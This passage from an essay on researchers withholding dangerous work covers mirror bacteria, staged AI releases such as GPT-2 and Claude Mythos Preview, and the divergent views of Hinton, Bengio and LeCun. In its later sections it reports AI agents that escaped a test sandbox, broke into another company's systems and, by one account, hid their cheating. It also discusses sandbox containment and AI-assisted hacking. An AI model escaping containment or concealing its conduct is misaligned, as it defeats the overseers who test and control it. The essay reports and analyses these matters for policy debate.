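Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, replied to the point about food when he spoke to Zadeh. He accepts that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural ones, but he thinks they could live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol, and with few predators would still multiply faster than they died. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has measured how growth would compare with death. Ellington's objection seems stronger for soil and oceans, where many microbes compete, than for the bloodstream, where few bacteria normally live. The sugars show that the immune system might detect a mirror bacterium to some extent, but not that it would respond strongly enough.

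The most extreme descriptions of the danger go beyond the evidence. McCarty and Moorhouse, who support the ban, think mirror bacteria are unlikely to wipe out every animal species, because some immune systems might happen to recognise them and some habitats are too cold for them. A few common antibiotics would probably still work against them. Adamala and colleagues answer that no one could deliver treatments to wild plants and animals across the world, so medicine could prevent only a fraction of the harm.

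Other objections concern timing. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Ellington complains that people are discussing the problem 25 years too early. He wonders whether similar fears would have stopped the development of the transistor because of what social media later did to young people. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that the "doomsday scenario" distracts from measurable biological threats.

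Kalra and colleagues reply that waiting for clearer evidence will not work here, because there may be few warning signs and the result of the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. Acting early would also disrupt little, since no industry yet depends on mirror cells. Titus is right that attention and money are limited, but deciding not to fund one kind of organism takes little of either. His complaint is more persuasive against large programmes to prepare for a mirror pandemic.

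Nobody can make mirror life yet, which is a drawback for the supporters too. Scientists can easily agree to renounce something they can't make, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do if a valuable drug were one step away. Glass expects that a company may one day promise to build mirror life safely and ask the public to trust it.

### The dispute over the mirror ribosome

Zhu has worked for a decade towards a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemists can. In 2025 he wrote that his laboratory was still years from making one. Adamala regards the ribosome as the natural place to stop, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass warned that the usual forecast of ten to thirty years for a mirror cell would no longer hold once somebody had made a mirror ribosome.

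Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a machine that makes proteins and a living organism, and he warns colleagues not to let anxiety distort their judgment of what is unknown. He has a personal stake in the outcome, but so do scientists who have publicly warned of catastrophe. Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would survive, but he suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

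Banning the mirror ribosome would stop research with possible medical uses. Whether a ban is worth that loss depends on how hard the remaining steps to a mirror cell are, which participants at the workshop listed as an open question. Those steps look hard today, since nobody has built a self-sustaining cell from scratch even with ordinary molecules. But biologists are trying to do that for other reasons, and their success would make a mirror cell easier to build even if all mirror research stopped. A decision to allow the ribosome would therefore need regular review.

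Some critics also question the funding behind the warning. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, notes that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded the early research, while philanthropies concerned with threats to humanity's long-term future have supported the campaign against mirror life. Zadeh suggests that people with this outlook may give great weight to a very unlikely disaster. The funding helps explain why anyone looked for the danger in 2019. It doesn't affect whether an immune cell could detect a mirror bacterium, but it may influence who gets invited to discuss the risk.

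### Meetings and policies, 2025 to 2026

Members of the group founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that pays for discussion of the risks. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an appeal for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester that year to examine the problem.

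The fund also requested the National Academies workshop, where opinion was more divided than in the *Science* article. Participants differed on how mirror cells would fare in nature, and one said that significant evidence to assess the threat was lacking. Some wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. One participant thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

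*A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes another workshop, which the fund helped support. The more than 125 attendees focused on how rules and public discussion might develop alongside the science, and did not debate whether anyone should ever do such work.

International bodies have mostly sided with the 38. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, though Charo noted that UNESCO cannot enforce one. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

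Funders have more direct power, because mirror life would require large and sustained investment. The Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have adopted similar policies, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She wants the large funders and scientific publishers to enforce it, though she acknowledged that this would stop only legitimate work.

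In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues advised the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so. The usual argument for building a technology before a rival does not apply here, because an American mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from a Chinese one, and either could endanger the whole world. The study recommends working openly with China, because an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

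It is not entirely clear who still wants to build a mirror cell. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated this goal. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be actively working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Both can be true, because a laboratory can have the goal without a current project. Zhu works on mirror molecules rather than mirror organisms, and he has not accepted the proposed limit on ribosomes.

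Many of the scientists involved planned to discuss red lines at a conference in Singapore in September 2026. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still estimated that mirror life was ten to thirty years away, the same range Zimmer had reported two years earlier.

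## AI researchers who withheld models and findings, 2019 to 2026

The biologists who gave up on mirror life had nothing to withhold, because nobody had made a mirror cell. AI researchers have usually had to decide how much of a model to release after building it and finding out what it can do. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy and run. A company that keeps the weights private can choose who uses the model and cut off their access later, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

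### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text, often fluently for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model for fear of malicious uses and releasing a much smaller one "as an experiment in responsible disclosure". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media.

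OpenAI then published larger versions over nine months. In a staged release like this, a developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions first and watches for misuse. MIT Technology Review dates the policy to May, so OpenAI may have chosen this approach only after deciding to withhold the model.

| Size of model (parameters, the adjustable numbers in it) | Released | How often readers found its best news stories credible |
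|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | About 66% |
| 774 million | August 2019 | About 75% |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | About 75% |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, two of OpenAI's outside partners, tested how credible readers found news stories written by GPT-2. They had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers rated the stories from the two largest models about as credible as the newspaper's own. In a later test without hand-picking, the largest model did only slightly better than the next largest. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

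OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, but most of its flags would be false if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be false. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute, who trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, found that a different detector missed most of the resulting text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion.

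OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, after finding little sign of misuse. Its staff had watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing it, but almost nobody built anything. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had drawn some would-be misusers to the model. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

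Secrecy was also becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. By November there were larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

One of the replicators, Connor Leahy, was a student at the Technical University of Munich. He planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. That June, he explained that the issue was larger than GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and the field needed accepted habits of caution before then. In August, two researchers linked to Brown University published a similar model, partly to show how easily others could build one. Leahy's restraint therefore did little to limit access to the capability, which is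 consistent with the unilateralist's curse. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which built and published open alternatives to OpenAI's next model, and he has since campaigned for strict limits on AI development.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how good the model was. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without giving evidence. OpenAI's defenders replied that it was establishing a norm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. Both sides had a point. The announcement did win OpenAI attention, and a field loses least by practising caution on a model that turns out to be harmless.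 The norm spread a little. GROVER's developers, whose similar model was designed to write and detect fake news, held back their largest versions at first, and the company Hugging Face did the same with a model of its own.

### A drug-discovery tool that proposed poisons

In 2022, scientists who had never thought of their work as dangerous also had to decide what to withhold. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to look for new medicines, and its software normally avoided toxic molecules. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited the company to a conference on how people might misuse new technology. To prepare, the scientists tested whether their software could propose toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

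Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described the test in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The company's scientists had spent years predicting toxicity to avoid it, and had not considered that the same predictions could be used to find toxic molecules. They worked on computers and associated such risks with laboratories that handle germs or poisons.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) reported that software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers published the general result as a warning but withheld the new molecules and the details someone would need to repeat the work. They made none of the chemicals, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction. The immediate danger was smaller than a reader might infer from the number of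 molecules, because a poisoner would still have to make the substance and existing nerve agents are already deadly. Similar software was publicly available, so the warning probably did more good than the secrecy. The company also said it would restrict access to its own software, which required little change because the software was a commercial product and the company already controlled who used it.

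### Safety and commercial secrecy

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave the model's test scores but not its size, training data, training method or the computing power used to train it. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

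Few companies have been so frank about their reasons, and an outsider usually cannot tell which one led a company to withhold something. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld both the training method and a description of the training data. The method could help a careless developer as well as a competitor. The description would be of little use to a terrorist, but it might help a competitor or someone suing over copyright.

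In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its researchers wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Google had reason to regret its earlier openness, since in 2017 its researchers had published the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. A company may slow a race by keeping discoveries about how to build stronger models to itself. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepMind was also reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Withholding evidence of a model's weaknesses mainly protects the company that sells it.

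### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI's, announced a model that it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write programs that exploited such flaws. The company expected other developers' models to have the same ability before long, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first. (OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September for a different reason, the model's own behaviour in tests.)

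Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Its written safety policy had not required any of this, as it noted in the document it published with the model. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

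The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's in 2019. He thought OpenAI's caution had been reasonable but vague, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. The difference is real, because the software flaws already existed and their maintainers could confirm them.

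Restricting the model also concentrated power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had the means to attack almost every well-known software project. The article added that thieves had a stronger reason to steal the model's weights. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

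The tightest restrictions on Mythos Preview lasted eight weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The company wrote that a wider release would need highly robust safeguards, and that no developer it knew of, itself included, had yet built them. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version of a model in the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 automatically passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it seems to have given up some precision, since it admitted that Fable 5 would turn away some legitimate security work.

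Fable 5 also did not answer requests related to distillation, the training of another model to imitate its answers. As with GPT-4, the restriction served both safety and profit. Blocking distillation slows the spread of dangerous skills to models without safeguards and protects a product that costs twice as much as Anthropic's previous best model.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but published one of the model's most striking results almost in full. The result was a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how the model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of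 roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. It reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published code should recover a key in under four hours on a large server. The larger versions remained impractical to break. But short keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and it would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength.

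Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it, and released working code only for the smallest version. Nobody used HAWK to protect real messages, so publication endangered no one, and it revealed the weakness before the scheme could become a standard. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already depend on, but left the question for wider discussion. Repairing a scheme in worldwide use could take years, so the case for telling only a few people would be much stronger. But keeping the flaw secret for that long would leave everyone else exposed to any attacker who found it independently.

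### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until somebody else releases one as capable. Other companies can do this, but open-weight models are the larger worry because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies. The best recent open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and several groups have measured how far they trail closed models.

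In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking skills on separate tasks and in simulated company networks. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The American standards agency NIST assessed a single Chinese model.

| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Months behind |
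|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| NIST | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |

The true lag may be somewhat longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. Comparisons with public models also leave out anything companies are still withholding.

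An open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview at hacking in about October or November 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate, so the head start defenders gained in April is probably almost over.

The delay was useful only if people used it to repair software. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that verifying, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck, although many partners also used the model to write repairs.

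A security fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders therefore have to distribute fixes quickly.

In August, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to the company's page for *GLM-5.3*. Two weeks may be enough to warn partners and find obvious mistakes, but it is hardly enough to fix vulnerable software around the world, and the safeguards matter less once the weights are public and anyone can remove them.

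Some security specialists think withholding models is pointless. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two older closed models. The hacker claimed to have permission, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. He is probably right that such models will spread, but preparation takes time, and he concedes that open-weight models could not yet run whole attacks unaided. A delay of a few months helps organisations that use the time to fix their systems.

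Announcing a withheld capability reduces the time gained by withholding it. American physicists in 1940 tried to keep the whole subject of fission out of print, whereas Anthropic told its competitors what was possible and withheld the means. But Anthropic could hardly have organised repairs at so many companies without telling anyone why.

### What outsiders cannot check

The main drawback of withholding is that people outside the company cannot check how large the risk is. They may be unable to tell a real danger from marketing, and may miss a danger the company has overlooked. Anthropic admitted that, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it had discovered mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also wrote that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgement.

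Schneier returned to the subject in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He wrote that Anthropic, by refusing to release details, was in effect saying "trust us". His first claim fits poorly with AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. But readers could not run Mythos Preview to check this themselves, so they had to rely on institutions with access.

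Anthropic offered one way to check its claims later. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the secret description. When the company reveals the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A matching hash shows that Anthropic knew of a particular flaw, but not how serious the undisclosed flaws are as a group. The HAWK attack is much better evidence of the model's ability because other cryptographers can run the attack code. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reported the weakness, although the university's own researchers had helped design HAWK.

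Outside testers can examine a withheld model directly, but they depend on the developer for access and may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 study, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects such as Glasswing. In October the company expanded its own programme for vetting security professionals, with three levels of access, and still decided who qualified.

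## Hinton, Bengio and the founders of deep learning who disagree with them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio each concluded that this work might lead to catastrophe. LeCun saw the same results and did not change his mind. By then it was too late for any of them to withhold their main discoveries, which had been public for years.

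A deep-learning system is a network of simple units in layers, and it learns by adjusting the weights on the connections between them. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition network that won over much of the field to deep learning. LeCun developed a type of network suited to images, which banks used to read cheques. Bengio worked on language. His group's "attention" mechanism lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text, and it led to the design of current language models. Bengio is now the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

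### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had long thought that machines were 30 to 50 years or more from overtaking people. In May 2023 he told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he no longer believed this. One reason was progress he had not expected, such as a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. The other was that, while trying to design computers that would save energy by working more like brains, he came to think that digital machines have an advantage worth the extra energy they use.

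Copies of a digital network have the same weights, so thousands of them can train on different data and pool the changes to their weights, giving each copy what all of them have learned. People have to share knowledge by talking, which transmits about 39 bits per second. Bengio uses this figure in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* to explain Hinton's point that digital networks can share knowledge much faster than people can. Someone speaking at that rate would need about 13,000 years to recite a trillion 16-bit weights, which a fast network connection could copy in under an hour.

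This is a good reason to think that a digital system could come to know more than any person, but not that it would do harm. Hinton has a second argument for that, which Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* after Hinton had briefed American senators. An AI system pursuing a goal people gave it may adopt subgoals that nobody asked for, which could include getting rid of people if they were in its way.

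Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. Rotblat, by contrast, had been forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it. He has a better claim to this excuse than most people, since several researchers discovered backpropagation independently. But he and a few colleagues kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, so without him the technology might have arrived noticeably later. Metz also reported that Hinton used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet ideas,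 but had stopped.

After sharing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton distinguished guilt over doing something a person knew was wrong from regret over something they would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said he felt the second kind of regret. His account seems right for 1986, when nobody had evidence of danger, but less convincing for his last years at Google, when other researchers had already described the danger in print.

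By the autumn of 2026 Hinton was more worried than when he left. At a lecture series in his name in Toronto that November, he said that he and his colleagues had always assumed smarter neural networks would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The same month he said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, and that it could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

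Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that this figure has no basis in science. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (exchange reported in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that no data could produce such a number, but Hinton's conclusion hardly depends on it, since few people would board the bus at 1% either. The comparison is weakened, though, by the fact that a researcher who refuses to build AI, unlike a passenger who stays off the bus, is still exposed to what everyone else builds.

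Hinton's answer to this is to slow everyone down. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he told Kennedy (2026) that it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced that it should press on for fear that China would get there first. He also said people could still do a lot to prevent the worst but were putting far too little effort into it.

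### Bengio's account of his own delay

Bengio has described his change of mind more fully than anyone else in the field. He wrote in 2023 that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his research because its results seemed so far from human abilities. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, AI researcher Stuart Russell's book about the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but didn't apply it to his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he went on "somehow looking the other way". He did take up more immediate problems, such as autonomous weapons and discrimination by algorithms.

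When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, and GPT-4, which followed in March, was clearly better at reasoning, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed. Bengio had spent more than two years working on a way to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

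In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which no leading company did. Bengio signed the letter, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not.

Bengio told TIME that summer that it was like discovering he had been building a bomb. He began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. He took Szilard's side in the old argument with Fermi over the chain reaction. He argued that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but that people who have to make decisions should take precautions before the question is settled.

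Bengio has come to judge himself more harshly. In 2023 he called his earlier attitude wrong and short-sighted, and admitted that he was probably still biased in some ways. In October 2026, in the essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, he wrote that he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An honest mistake about timing would also explain much of what he did. Few researchers in 2019 expected anything like GPT-4 by 2023, and Bengio revised his forecast within months when the evidence went against it. His own account suggests a milder kind of motivated reasoning, in which he accepted that the risk existed and then avoided thinking about it.

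### LawZero and AI without goals

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Its early supporters included the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany. Part of the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

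LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. Companies train their current models to pursue goals such as completing a task or pleasing a user, and a system rewarded for results can learn to deceive people or resist being switched off. A Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade anyone, so it should have no reason to lie. Scientists could use it to generate and test explanations. It could also check the plans of an ordinary AI agent. For example, it could estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and another program could block the action if that chance was too high.

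In January 2026 Bengio said that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin". He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. Goldman adds that this confidence came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough, and Bengio admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risks share his confidence.

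The most serious objection is that a Scientist AI may come too late. Bengio hopes to finish it "in a reasonable number of years", before the companies' systems become powerful enough to cause terrible harm, but by October he was writing that LawZero lacked time. It also has much less money than its competitors. The Canadian and German commitment is worth a little over 200 million US dollars, while Anthropic has committed a trillion to infrastructure.

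People might also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with goals. In 2023 Bengio warned that anyone could easily turn a question-answering system into an agent that acts on the internet, as hobbyists had done with a program called AutoGPT. If people asked an honest predictor which action would most likely achieve some aim and then took that action, they would have built an agent. A Scientist AI looks more promising as a check on other companies' agents, but those companies would have to agree to use it, or governments would have to make them.

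Bengio knows that a technical solution isn't enough, and in September 2026 he put the political case to the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* argues that the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature" but the product of their own choices. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they release it. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and the reporting of all security incidents. Requiring proof of safety before training would put the burden of proof on the people building the technology, as the biologists who gave up mirror life did. But hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and whole companies depend on the work that Bengio wants to restrict.

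Bengio told the interviewer Wiblin that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable to him. Taken literally, that rule would exclude waiting as well as building, since in his view no available course brings the risk below 1%. It makes more sense as a reason to try many approaches at once, which is how he used it.

### LeCun's case for continuing

LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, said in July 2026 that he considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He wants to build systems with a "world model", an internal picture of how the physical world works that lets them predict the results of their actions. In Seoul in October, he said that today's AI mostly replays knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. He added that progress comes gradually in one field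 after another, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

He also thinks that safety is an ordinary engineering problem. He said in Seoul that, with suitable standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, had sketched how this might work. The system would plan its actions to minimise a cost function, and designers would fix part of that function so that learning could never change it. The fixed part could, for example, always penalise a robot for moving fast near a person.

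In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He also believes that the warnings about AI do harm by terrifying the public and causing some AI company staff real distress.

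LeCun has a commercial interest in his opinion, because AMI Labs sells an alternative to language models. But he left a senior job to act on it, which is some evidence that he is sincere. He is less fair to his opponents when he attributes much of their alarm to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One of LawZero's funders has roots in that movement, but Bengio changed his mind two years before LawZero existed, and he attributes the change to something else.

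### The premises on which they part

| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will current methods lead to AI smarter than people? | Yes, and people may have only a couple of years to adapt | Probably; in 2023 he expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years | No, such AI first has to understand the physical world |
| What do the escapes of 2026 show? | A danger that people had dismissed as science fiction is real | Companies cannot control their agents | Companies built bad sandboxes |
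| Can people safely give a powerful system goals? | Nobody knows how, because it may adopt harmful subgoals | Not yet, so the safe starting point is a system without any | Yes, with permanent limits |
| What should happen now? | Slow down and put much more effort into safety | Require proof of safety and build AI without goals | Continue, with engineering standards |

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software makes the first disagreement less reassuring. Those two skills are most of what an AI system needs to break into computers or help design its successor. A system could do a great deal of damage with them even if it couldn't do physical chores such as clearing a dinner table.

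On the second question, Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had acted against instructions and tried to hide their cheating, while LeCun says they did as they were told. Both descriptions can be true of the same event. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to get a better score on an assigned task is pursuing the goal people gave it by a means they had forbidden. This is a small-scale example of Hinton's argument about subgoals. LeCun's remedy, a better sandbox, would probably have prevented the incident, but it works only while the sandbox's builders are better at security than the system inside.

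LeCun's comparison with aircraft depends on failures being small at first. Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes and correcting what had gone wrong. If AI progresses gradually, developers can learn from minor accidents in the same way, and the incidents of 2026 did come before any catastrophe. Hinton replies that if an AI system takes over, "you don't get a second chance". So the two men disagree more about whether enough smaller failures will come before the worst one, and whether companies will correct the mistakes that cause them, than about how careful to be.

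The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 avoids most of these disagreements. According to Nichols, more than 400 people signed it, including nearly 70 Canadians, Hinton and Bengio among them. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models during tests and to record every failure, with the reports eventually becoming public. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the problem is leaky sandboxes has as much reason to want this as someone who fears extinction. The request is also modest, because it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar international board, with wider powers over testing and release.

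### Redmon and Christiano

Joseph Redmon stopped researching computer vision because of harm he could already see. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he led the development of YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images and video, and published it for anyone to use. In a 2018 paper on its third version, he worried about surveillance and war, and noted that the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded him. When he announced on Twitter in February 2020 that he had stopped, he said that he loved the work but that the military uses and the threat to privacy had become impossible to ignore.

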